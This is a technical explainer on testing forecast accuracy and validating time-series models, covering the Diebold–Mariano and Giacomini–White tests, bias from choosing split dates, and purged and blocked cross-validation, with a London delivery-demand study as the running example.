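A random walk shows the size of the effect. Suppose each day's value is the previous day's value plus an independent, normally distributed shock with mean zero and variance σ². The best forecast for any future day is the last observed value, and the error of an h-day-ahead forecast is the sum of the next h shocks. With h = 7, the error of a forecast issued on day 100 is the sum of the shocks on days 101 to 107, and the error of a forecast issued on day 102 is the sum of the shocks on days 103 to 109. The two errors share five of their seven shocks.

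In general, the errors of forecasts issued j days apart have h − j shocks in common. Each error has variance hσ², so their correlation is

(h − j)σ² / (hσ²) = 1 − j/h

For normal variables with mean zero, the correlation between the squares is the square of the correlation. The squared errors therefore have a correlation of (1 − j/h)². When many equally variable numbers are correlated, the variance of their average is larger than it would be under independence by a factor of one plus twice the sum of the correlations:

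**1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/h)² = 1 + (h − 1)(2h − 1)/(3h)**

The sum over j from 1 to h − 1 simplifies because it contains the squares 1², 2², …, (h − 1)², each divided by h².

| Horizon h, in days | Variance multiplied by | Independent origins equivalent to 197 daily ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 197 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 131 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 42 |
| 14 | 9.4 | 21 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 10 |

The Citi Bike forecasts are for one day ahead, so the first row applies. With a seven-day horizon, 197 daily origins would carry about as much information as 42 independent ones.

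For London, moving the outer origin daily instead of weekly would therefore add little information. It would give 211 origins instead of 31, but they would be equivalent to only about 45 independent ones. Even with reuse, the number of fits per series and base model would rise from 65 to 443.

The gain can disappear completely when the evaluator compares two methods. If the forecasts are f and g and the outcome is y, the difference between their squared errors is

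(y − f)² − (y − g)² = (g − f)(2y − f − g)

Suppose method g always forecasts two deliveries more than method f. The difference between their squared errors then depends on the errors rather than their squares, so the correlation between differences at origins j days apart is 1 − j/h, and the variance of the mean difference is multiplied by h. With h = 7, the 211 daily origins would be worth 211/7, or about 30 independent ones, which is no better than 31 weekly origins. If the gap between the forecasts changes sign often, the correlation is weaker.

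Errors in real demand forecasts are usually less persistent than those of a random walk. If demand varied independently from day to day around a known weekly pattern, the seven-day-ahead errors from successive origins would be uncorrelated. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the correlation from the data.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a test that allows for correlated forecast errors and works with almost any measure of accuracy. For each origin t, let d(t) be method A's loss minus method B's, where the loss could be the squared error or the absolute error. With n origins, the steps are:

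1. Calculate the average difference, d̄.
2. Estimate how differences k origins apart vary together: γ(k) = (1/n) Σ (d(t) − d̄)(d(t − k) − d̄).
3. Add these up to get the *long-run variance*, V = γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + … + γ(h − 1)].
4. Calculate **DM = d̄ / √(V/n)**.

In large samples, DM has roughly a standard normal distribution if the two methods are equally accurate, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The sum in step 3 stops at h − 1 because the errors of good h-step forecasts share no shocks when their origins are h or more steps apart. Here h is the horizon divided by the step between outer origins, rounded up. It is 1 for London and 5 for the household electricity study, which has weekly origins and a 30-day horizon.

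In short samples, V tends to be too small, which makes DM too large. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997) therefore multiply DM by

**√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]**

One version of the Diebold-Mariano test compares its statistic with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a higher threshold for significance than the normal distribution. The Real Statistics tutorial *Diebold-Mariano Test* favors this version, especially for small samples.

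For example, suppose that two methods forecast demand two weeks ahead from 12 weekly origins. Method A's absolute error minus method B's, in deliveries, is

5, 7, 4, 2, −1, 0, 3, 6, 5, 1, −2, 0

The average difference is 2.5 in favour of B. The variance γ(0) is 7.92 and the covariance γ(1) between neighbouring differences is 4.27, so V = 7.92 + 2 × 4.27 = 16.46. This gives DM = 2.5/√(16.46/12) = 2.13. The small-sample factor is √[(12 + 1 − 4 + 2/12)/12] = 0.874.

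| Calculation | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the 12 differences as independent | 3.08 | 0.002 |
| Diebold–Mariano | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| With the small-sample correction | 1.87 | 0.09 |

Method B looks clearly better until the evaluator allows for the overlap and the small number of origins.

The target periods of London's 31 weekly differences do not overlap. With the correction, the threshold is 2.04, so an average difference is significant if it exceeds about 0.37 times the standard deviation of the weekly differences. The tuned forest's advantage of 0.0017 would therefore be significant only if that standard deviation were below about 0.0046.

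This calculation ignores the correlation due to shared estimation and training data. Adding terms to V accounts for it, but each term has to be estimated from the same few numbers. McCracken found that the test was inaccurate in large samples with h − 1 terms, which left out some correlations, and in small samples with N − 1 terms, which were too many to estimate. A cut-off that increases slowly with the number of forecasts worked best. For 31 forecasts the cut-off is four, and if the term for lag k has the common weight 1 − k/4, the sum includes correlations up to three weeks apart. London's forests share training weeks over the same range.

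The evaluator can also avoid estimating the correlations, for example by dividing 30 of the London weeks into five blocks of six, averaging the differences within each block and running an ordinary t-test on the five averages. Most of the short-lived correlation stays within the blocks. However, with only five averages, the test can detect only a large difference. Staněk adapted this kind of test and the Diebold–Mariano test to use the models' errors on their own training data as well. If the process is stationary, the adapted tests have considerably more *power*, meaning that they detect a real difference more often.

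### Testing models or testing methods

Economists have developed two kinds of test for comparing estimated models, and they can give opposite answers. In an earlier example, model A had 35 coefficients, while model B used only seven of them and left out some weak but real effects. The table shows their expected squared errors on new outcomes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| With the true coefficients | 100 | 110 |
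| With coefficients estimated from 140 observations | 125 | 115 |

The test in West (1996) is for whether two models would be equally accurate with their true coefficients, so it compares the numbers in the first row. With enough data, it would favour model A. Giacomini and White test whether the forecasts are equally accurate with the estimated coefficients, which is what a firm choosing a forecasting method needs to know. Their test compares the numbers in the second row and would favour model B.

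The second approach also suits a two-stage system better because a random forest has no short list of true coefficients. Giacomini and White point out that West's theory does not cover nonparametric methods, which include random forests. Their own theory covers any estimation procedure as long as the estimation window has a maximum length, so estimation error stays part of the comparison instead of shrinking to zero as more test data arrive.

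London's rolling design meets this condition. Every forecast depends on the latest 168 days of data, or on up to 189 days if the forest uses settings that are three weeks old. An expanding window has no maximum length, so Giacomini and White's proof does not apply to it. McCracken cites later work that extends such tests to expanding windows.

The forecaster also has to keep refitting the models. Giacomini and White included the case in which the forecaster estimates a model once and uses it throughout the test period, but McCracken showed that their proof fails there. Every difference in accuracy then contains the same estimation error, so the correlation between differences doesn't fade as they get further apart in time. In simulations, a test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis far more than 5% of the time, and more test data generally made this worse. The case is also a counterexample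 to Diebold's argument that the Diebold–Mariano test is valid whenever the mean and autocovariances of the differences are stable over time. An evaluator who trains each model once can still compare the two fitted models, but the test does not show which method would do better if both were trained again.

For McCracken's rolling windows, the test was much more accurate. At a one-step horizon, it rejected a true null hypothesis 3 to 7% of the time in most cases, and 9% with only 25 forecasts. At longer horizons, the rate reached 20% in small samples. The test also had little power, and usually detected a real difference between the two methods less than 20% of the time unless there were 1,000 forecasts. A non-significant result from 31 weeks is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

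### Nested models are not nested windows

In this literature, two models are *nested* when one contains the other as a special case. Model B is nested in model A because setting 28 of A's coefficients to zero gives B. This use of "nested" is unrelated to the inner and outer windows of a two-stage evaluation, which can compare models whether or not they are nested.

Nested models cause a problem for West's approach. If A's extra coefficients are truly zero, the two models make identical forecasts at their true coefficients. The loss differences and their variance are then zero, so DM no longer has its usual normal distribution. Clark and McCracken (2001) worked out tests and critical values for this case. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-Of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, add that the same problem can occur when neither model contains the other. Two models with different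 predictors reduce to the same forecast if none of the predictors has any real effect.

In Giacomini and White's approach, estimation error keeps the two models' forecasts different, so the same test works for nested and non-nested models. This is useful for two-stage systems. If the second stage takes a weighted average of three base forecasts, it reduces to a single base model when that model has a weight of one and the others have zero. Testing whether the second stage improves on SARIMA, one of the base models, therefore means comparing nested models.

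### Predicting which method will do better

A firm might want to know whether one method is better under certain conditions, even if the two are equally accurate on average. Giacomini and White's main test is for this purpose, and its null hypothesis is that nothing known at the forecast origin helps predict which method will be more accurate.

For London, the evaluator could try to predict each week's difference from the previous week's. For one-step forecasts, Giacomini and White's calculation is as follows:

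1. For each week, write down the difference d and the product of d and the previous week's difference.
2. Regress a column of ones on these two columns, without an intercept.
3. Multiply the R² of this regression, calculated without subtracting means, by the number of weeks.

With two columns, the result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 5.99. London has 30 usable weeks, so R² would have to exceed 0.20. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, Giacomini and White suggest regressing the differences on the same predictors and choosing the method with the lower predicted loss for the next period. In Manchester, the random forest's advantage over SARIMA was 0.03 before the shift in demand and 0.30 after it, so recent differences would probably have helped predict later ones.

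The null hypothesis of this test is much stricter than it seems. The difference between two squared errors has an expected value of zero only if the forecasts are identical or the expected outcome is exactly midway between them, and one of these conditions must hold at every origin. If one method forecasts 90 deliveries and the other 110, the expected demand must be 100. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*, points out that three different methods cannot all be equally accurate in this sense. If the forest is tied with both XGBoost and LightGBM, then XGBoost and LightGBM must make the same forecasts.

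Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that the null hypothesis can never hold with a rolling window. McCracken found one case in which it does, where one method forecasts zero, the other forecasts the average of the last N observations, and the expected next value of the data is always half that average. McCracken considers this process strange and very unlikely to occur in economic data.

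McCracken found that the conditional test typically had low power, so it often fails to reject its null hypothesis even though that hypothesis is almost certainly false. With longer horizons and few forecasts, the version that uses past differences also rejected a true null hypothesis up to 40% of the time. A firm that has to choose one method and keep it is therefore better off testing the average difference. The conditional test is most useful when there is a specific reason to expect the better method to change, such as a shift in demand.

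### Searching over window lengths and split dates

These tests assume that the evaluator chose the windows before seeing the results. Choosing them afterwards produces the same kind of bias as picking the best of many models. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated the effect of choosing when the test period begins. Using expanding windows, they compared a simple model with one that had an extra, useless coefficient. A researcher who tries every starting date between 10% and 90% of the way through the record and reports the smallest p-value will get one below 5% about 15% of the time. Trying only dates between 80% and 90% still gives a rate above 10%.

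If the extra coefficient is useless, the smallest p-value tends to come from a late starting date, which leaves a short test period. If the coefficient has a real effect, the smallest p-value is more likely to come from an early one. A significant result from a short test period at the end of a long record is therefore suspect. Hansen and Timmermann recommend an early starting date, which makes the test more powerful, and propose a test that accounts for the search over starting dates. A researcher who picks the best date needs a p-value of about 1% or less to keep the true error rate at 5%. London's test period begins 44% of the way through the record. Starting much earlier would leave too little data for the inner windows.

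Rossi and Inoue study the length of the estimation window. Published studies of monthly exchange rates, for example, used windows of 93, 120 and 216 observations, and researchers rarely report results for more than one length. Trying several lengths and reporting the best makes significant results too common. Using one arbitrary length can miss a real difference that would appear at another.

Their solution is to calculate the test statistic for every window length in a range and use either the largest value or the average. Each has its own critical values that account for the search. They recommend a range from 15% to 85% of the record. For London, this would be 58 to 327 days, although 327 days would leave only eight test weeks. In a two-stage system, each new estimation-set length also requires new base forecasts, so the search would take a lot of computation.

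When the question is about the forecasting method, the right answer can change with the window length. Suppose that a series has a mean of 2 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 20. Forecasting with the average of the last N days has an expected squared error of 400 + 400/N, while always forecasting zero has an expected squared error of 400 + 4. The two are equally accurate at N = 100, and the average is better only with longer windows. Significant differences in opposite directions at 50 and 300 days can therefore both be correct. For this case, Rossi and Inoue use the smallest statistic across the range of window lengths instead of the largest, so their test rejects the null hypothesis only if the methods differ significantly at every length.

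### The rank test in the London study

Rombouts and colleagues do not use the Diebold–Mariano test. They test significance by ranking the methods on each series and averaging the ranks across series. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than a *critical difference*. For k methods and n series, this is

**q √[k(k + 1)/(6n)]**

where q depends on k and is 3.10 for nine methods at the 5% level. Rombouts and colleagues ran the test on all levels of the London hierarchy, separately for each type of base forecast, and concluded that the random forest was the best method overall.

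The formula assumes independent series, but London's 408 series are all sums of the same 117 half-hourly area series. A delivery in Romford at 12:10 counts in Romford's half-hourly, hourly and daily series, and in the same three series for its zone and for the city. If the forest forecasts Romford's half-hours well, it will probably do well on Romford's hours too, so the two results are not independent evidence.

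The areas also share the same 31 test weeks. If the weather in those weeks happened to suit the forest, it would have done so in many areas at once. If a method's ranks on pairs of series have an average correlation of only 0.05, the variance of its average rank is 1 + 407 × 0.05, or about 21, times what it would be for 408 independent series. The 408 series are then equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

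| Number of independent series | Critical difference between nine methods |
|---|---|
| 408 | 0.6 ranks |
| 117 | 1.1 ranks |
| 19 | 2.8 ranks |

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but accounting for even such modest dependence could make a significant difference no longer significant.

Pooling the levels also hides differences between them. Of the 408 series, 351 are for areas, 54 for zones and three for the city, so the city has almost no influence on the result. With SARIMA as the base model, the forest had a lower error than SARIMA alone for half-hourly demand in the areas. For daily demand, its error was higher both in the areas (0.1002 against 0.0894) and in the city. Stuart sets couriers' pay by area and half-hour, so it needs a test at that level, while a planner who sets daily budgets needs one for daily demand.

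An evaluator can allow for the dependence between series by combining them before testing. The evaluator averages the difference in scaled error over the 117 areas for each of the 31 weeks, then applies the Diebold–Mariano test to the 31 averages. Any correlation between areas is part of the week-to-week variation in these averages. This gives up the apparent precision of hundreds of series, but the data cover only 31 weeks.

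If the evaluator prefers ranks, for instance because a few areas have extreme errors, resampling weeks has the same advantage. A program draws blocks of four consecutive weeks at random until it has about 31 weeks, uses the same weeks for every area, and ranks the methods again. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the average ranks depend on which weeks are in the test. Drawing blocks keeps together most neighbouring weeks whose forests shared training data.

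## Rolling evaluation compared with blocked and purged cross-validation

Rolling evaluation never uses later data to forecast earlier periods, but it leaves much of the record untested. London's first 168 days, which include Christmas, are used for training but never for testing. With an expanding window, the first origin would also have less than half as much training data as the last.

*Cross-validation* avoids both drawbacks by not requiring the training data to come before the test data. In k-fold cross-validation, the evaluator splits the record into k parts, tests on each part in turn and trains on all the others. With five parts, every London day would be a test day, and every model would train on 308 of the 385 days.

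The drawback is that a model with data on both sides of a test day has an easier task than a forecaster. Suppose the deviations of an area's daily demand from its usual weekly pattern have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.8 one day apart, 0.8² two days apart, and so on. The table shows the smallest expected squared error a model can reach for different distances to the nearest data.

| Days to the nearest data | Data before the test day only | Data on both sides |
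|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 22 |
| 4 | 83 | 71 |
| 7 | 96 | 92 |
| 14 | 100 | 100 |

A random split usually leaves training data one day away on both sides of each test day, so it would give an error near 22. A firm that forecasts a week ahead has an error between 36 and 96.

### Removing the periods around the test data

Several schemes keep the later training data but remove the periods closest to the test data. In the diagram, E marks training periods, V marks test periods, x marks removed periods, and a dot marks periods the split does not use.

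```
period               1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20
rolling              E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  V  V  V  V  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
random 5-fold        E  E  V  E  E  E  V  E  E  E  E  V  E  E  E  E  E  V  E  E
blocked 5-fold       E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  V  V  V  V  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E
h-block              E  E  E  E  E  E  E  x  x  V  x  x  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E
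hv-block             E  E  E  E  E  E  x  x  V  V  V  x  x  E  E  E  E  E  E  E
purged               E  E  E  E  E  E  x  x  V  V  V  V  x  x  E  E  E  E  E  E
purged + embargo     E  E  E  E  E  E  x  x  V  V  V  V  x  x  x  x  E  E  E  E
```

- *Blocked* cross-validation holds out unbroken stretches instead of random periods, so only the periods at the edges of a stretch have training data next to them.
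- *h-block* cross-validation, which Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed in 1994, holds out one period at a time and removes the h periods on each side of it. Here h is 2.
- *hv-block* cross-validation, from Racine (2000), holds out a block of 2v + 1 periods and removes h periods on each side. Here v is 1 and h is 2.
- *Purged* cross-validation, from the financial researcher Marcos López de Prado, is for outcomes that span several periods, such as the return over the next three days. It removes every training row whose outcome shares a period with a test outcome.
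- An *embargo* removes some further rows after the test block.

In the last two lines of the diagram, each row's outcome covers the next three periods. The outcomes of test rows 9 to 12 therefore cover periods 10 to 15. Purging drops rows 7, 8, 13 and 14 because their outcomes overlap with those periods. A rolling test would also have to drop rows 7 and 8, because their outcomes are not yet available at period 9. The embargo removes rows 15 and 16 because their inputs describe the periods just before them, which the test outcomes also cover. Rows before the test block have no such inputs, so the embargo applies only after the block.

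In the demand example, removing six days on each side of a test day raises the error from 22 to 92, close to the 96 of a true week-ahead forecast. An estimate of 92 would be far too pessimistic for a firm that forecasts one day ahead, so the gap has to suit the forecast horizon. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, offer an alternative that removes no data. They give a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation suits correlated data, and a correction to the score for when it does not.

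### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that ordinary k-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. An autoregression turns the time series into rows, each with the last few values as inputs and the next value as the outcome. If the evaluator holds out the row for 10 May, that day's demand is still in the training data as an input in the rows for the following days.

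This looks like a leak, but it usually does little harm. Write the outcome as a predictable part μ plus an error ε, and call the forecast m. The squared error is

**(y − m)² = (μ − m)² + ε² + 2ε(μ − m)**

The evaluator wants to compare models by the first term, and ε² is the same for all of them. The last term averages to zero if the forecast is unrelated to ε. When the model includes enough past values, the errors in other rows carry no information about ε, so fitting those rows does not move the forecast towards it. When the model leaves something out, neighbouring errors are similar. A flexible model then partly fits the errors around 10 May, which moves its forecast towards ε and makes the last term negative, so the score is too good.

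Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that the last term is not exactly zero even with uncorrelated errors. A high ε on 10 May raises the inputs of the following rows, which changes the estimated coefficients and so the forecast for 10 May. The term is exactly zero for the last row of the record, because all its training data come earlier. The bias disappears as the record grows, but in a short record it can differ between models and change which one scores best. Lusompa does not measure the bias, but it is a reason for caution with, say, 50 monthly observations rather than thousands of half-hourly ones.

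Since the result depends on uncorrelated errors, the evaluator should check for correlation. The R function *CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman, runs k-fold cross-validation on autoregressions and includes a Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlated errors. *lassopack* (2019), a regression software package, suggests that the result also covers autoregressions with too many past values, as long as they have no other serious fault. If the errors remain correlated, *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) recommends testing on one observation at a time and leaving a gap around it.

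The result does not cover the base models in London. Their forecasts run up to a week ahead, so a surprise on Monday can raise the errors for the rest of the week. Hewamalage and colleagues also point out that some models cannot fill the gaps that cross-validation leaves in a series. Exponential smoothing, for instance, updates its estimate from one period to the next and has no natural way to use data from after a gap. Schemes that relax time order are therefore easier to use for the second stage of a system than for the first.

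### A limit on every scheme

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no scheme can train on most of the record, test on most of it and keep training data before test data. For a record of T periods, let:

- α be the share of the record in the smallest training set
- β be the share that the test sets cover together
- Λ be the largest share that any training set takes from after the start of its test set

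Then **α + β ≤ 1 + Λ**.

To prove the inequality, let p be the earliest test period. All test periods lie between p and T, so βT is at most T − p + 1. The training set for period p has at least αT periods, and at most p − 1 of them come before p. So at least αT − (p − 1) come after p, and this is at least αT − (1 − β)T. Dividing by T gives the inequality.

This argument holds for any data and any model. If training always comes first, Λ is zero and α + β cannot exceed 1. The table applies the formula to London's 385 days.

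| Scheme | α | β | Λ | Distance from a test day to the nearest later training day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, as in London | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | no later training data |
| One test on the last 77 days | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | no later training data |
| Blocked 5-fold | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 day |
| Blocked 5-fold, 7 days removed on each side | 0.76 | 1 | 0.78 | 8 days |

London's design reaches the limit exactly, since its 168 training days and 217 test days add up to 385. An expanding window would have the same α and β, but its average training set would be 273 days instead of 168.

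Li's other main result bounds the harm from later training data. It assumes that the loss never exceeds M and that the dependence between past and future fades as the gap between them grows. Later training data then change the expected loss at a test point by at most 2M times the strength of that dependence at the distance of the nearest later training period. The amount of later data does not affect the bound. However, a scheme can move the later data only so far from the test points. If each training set has 80% of London's days, the nearest later training day is at most 77 days from some test day.

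Li illustrates the difference between distance and amount with 3,000 simulated daily returns. The outcome is the total return over the next 20 days, and the inputs are four moving averages of past returns. The model finds the training day with the most similar inputs and copies its outcome. The true correlation between forecasts and outcomes is zero because the returns are purely random.

| Scheme | Correlation measured |
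|---|---|
| Random 5-fold | 0.318 |
| Blocked 5-fold | 0.004 |
| Purged 5-fold | 0.000 |
| Expanding window, ten test blocks | 0.017 |
| One test on the last 20% | 0.044 |

Random and blocked 5-fold train on the same amount of later data, but with random folds the training day most similar to a test day is usually close to it in time, so their 20-day outcomes share most of their returns. Removing two days on each side of every test day from the training data cut the false correlation from 0.34 to 0.13, and removing ten cut it to 0.01. The 0.044 from the single test is due to chance, with a standard error of 0.028.

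Copying the most similar day is about as prone to leakage as a method can be, so random folds would improve most other models' scores less. Li treats the autoregressions of Bergmeir and colleagues as the opposite case, in which the model cannot benefit from the leak.

The bound still holds when the process changes over time, but then it no longer makes the comparison a firm needs. A model trained on data from both before and after a collapse in demand has already learned the new level, but the firm's own model will not have learned it on the day of the collapse. Leaving a gap around the test data does not change this.

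### Comparisons on simulated and real series

Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared the schemes on stationary series. Cross-validation estimated forecast errors more accurately than a single test at the end of the record, and correlation between the parts caused no practical problem. They recommended blocked cross-validation. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo later simulated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. Cross-validation was again more accurate, provided the model was correctly specified.

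Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, argued that both comparisons favoured cross-validation because they set its average over many parts against a single test period and used stationary series. They therefore compared 11 ways of estimating error, on the same three processes and on 62 real half-hourly, hourly and daily series. They used each method to estimate a model's one-step error from the first 70% of a series, then refitted the model to that 70% and measured its actual error on the last 30%.

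On the simulated series, cross-validation again beat a single test period. Rolling schemes did best on one of the three processes and worst on another. On the real series, *repeated holdout* was the most accurate method. It draws ten origins at random, trains on the stretch before each one and tests on the stretch after it. A single test period was the second most accurate. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, and the methods that keep time order tended to overestimate it.

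Stationarity explains much of the difference. Ordinary cross-validation ranked first and repeated holdout second on the 31 real series that passed a stationarity test, but ordinary cross-validation was one of the worst methods on the other 31. Cerqueira and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values and found no noticeable effect.

Repeated holdout resembles London's design because both use several origins and training sets of equal length. The study's blocked expanding scheme cut the data into ten blocks and started testing on the second, so the first of its nine tests used only a tenth of the data for training. This probably made the scheme's estimates too pessimistic. The evidence therefore supports using several origins with a reasonably long training window at each, rather than preserving time order even when that leaves little training data.

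In finance, where rolling evaluation is called *walk-forward* testing, Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco (2024) reached a different conclusion on simulated markets. They preferred a combinatorial form of purged cross-validation, which holds out each possible combination of several blocks in turn. With six blocks and two held out, this gives 15 splits and tests every block five times. But they judged schemes by how well they avoid picking worthless strategies, which is easier with many test periods, rather than by how closely they estimate next month's error.

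### Different requirements for the outer score and the inner loop

The outer score has to estimate the size of the error accurately because the firm will plan around it, while the inner loop only has to rank the candidates correctly. If a scheme underestimates every candidate's error by 10%, the firm still picks the best one.

The underestimate is rarely equal across models, though, because flexible models gain most from nearby training data. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) estimated an icebreaker's fuel use from about 3.9 million records taken one second apart. With a random split, a random forest had an R² of 0.99 and XGBoost 0.98, where 1 is perfect. With a split in time order, they scored −0.36 and −0.10, worse than always predicting the average. Linear models with a penalty on large coefficients improved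 when the split followed time, and one of them, ridge regression, beat both tree methods in every comparison that respected time order. An inner loop with random splits would therefore have chosen the wrong kind of model. Records one second apart are an extreme case, but half-hourly demand has the same problem to a smaller degree.

A rolling inner loop can also bias model selection. Its early origins have little training data, and Li notes that this favours simple models, which need less. Li recommends purged cross-validation for the inner loop when the process seems stable, and an outer test that strictly follows time order and is not used to make any choices.

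### Holding out whole series

A global model learns from many series at once, so the evaluator can also hold out series. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, train a model on the history of some series and test it on the future of others. This keeps time order and makes the test harder, because the model has to forecast series it never trained on.

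The experiment tested ten kinds of neural network on 11 datasets with 5,776 series in all. For each dataset, each of seven schemes estimated the networks' errors and selected one network, which then forecast the last two horizons of every series. In one version, the schemes used only a random 70% of the series, so the other 30% were new in the final forecasts. The table shows results for the usual split by time and for a single random split of the series. Errors are scaled by those of a simple seasonal forecast.

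| | Split by time | Split by series and time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of series new: error of the chosen network | 0.883 | 0.858 |
| 30% of series new: average mistake in the estimated error | 0.109 | 0.141 |
| No new series: error of the chosen network | 0.849 | 0.864 |
| No new series: average mistake in the estimated error | 0.092 | 0.109 |

When new series appeared, the split by series picked better networks even though its error estimates were less accurate. Without new series, the split by time picked better networks and gave more accurate error estimates. Almost three quarters of the gain in the first row comes from one weather dataset with 21 series, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The conclusion is still plausible, because a firm should test networks on the task it will face.

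The scheme suits a firm that often opens new delivery areas and trains one model for all of them, but not the London forests, because each area has its own forest and a new area would have none.

### Leaving out each validation week in turn

In the London tuning step, Rombouts and colleagues leave out each of the four validation weeks in turn. This is blocked cross-validation with four folds and no gap, so three of the four scores come from a learner that trained on weeks after the one being scored.

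Leaving out whole weeks is much safer than leaving out random rows, because a rainy evening raises demand for several half-hours in a row and in neighbouring areas. If random rows were left out, a learner could train on the demand at 19:00 and 20:00 and then score well at 19:30. Leaving out whole weeks keeps the entire evening in either the training data or the held-out data. Purging would remove nothing, because each row's outcome covers a single half-hour.

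Some dependence remains between the weeks. When the base model repeats last week's value, a held-out week's demand is also the input for the next week. The same happens in an autoregression, so Bergmeir and colleagues' result suggests that this dependence does little harm if the learner's errors are uncorrelated from week to week.

A trend causes more trouble. As an extreme case, suppose that demand in a slot rises by one delivery a week and the learner forecasts the average of its training weeks. The table shows the squared error from the trend alone under four inner schemes. At the outer origin, the learner trains on all four weeks and has a squared error of 6.25 in the test week.

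| Inner scheme | Training rows | Weeks scored | Squared error from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out each week in turn | 714 each time | 4 | 2.2 |
| Leave out each week and its neighbours | 238 or 476 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Rolling origins within the four weeks | 238, 476, 714 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Train on the first three weeks, score the last | 714 | 1 | 4.0 |

Leaving out each week in turn understates the effect of the trend because the middle weeks have training data on both sides. Rolling origins do little better, since their early tests are only a short way ahead of a short training set. Removing the neighbouring weeks comes closest, but it leaves as little as a quarter of the 952 rows that the final forest trains on, and so would favour settings that suit small tables. Scoring only the last week avoids this, though a single unusual week could determine which settings are chosen.

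These distortions can lead to the wrong settings, but they cannot make the outer score too good, because all four validation weeks come before the outer origin. The outer score includes any test-week errors that result from poor settings.

However, the outer scores do not show how well the inner scheme ranks settings. XGBoost gained a lot from tuning, but Rombouts and colleagues searched only learning rates between 0.01 and 0.05, well below the default of 0.3. Much of the gain may come from that range, regardless of which combination scored best over the four weeks. The random forest is a better test because its search range included the default settings, and its gain from tuning was only 0.6%. An evaluator could rerun the tuning with each of the four inner schemes on the stored base forecasts. Scoring only the last week would need a quarter as many fits as leaving out each week in turn.
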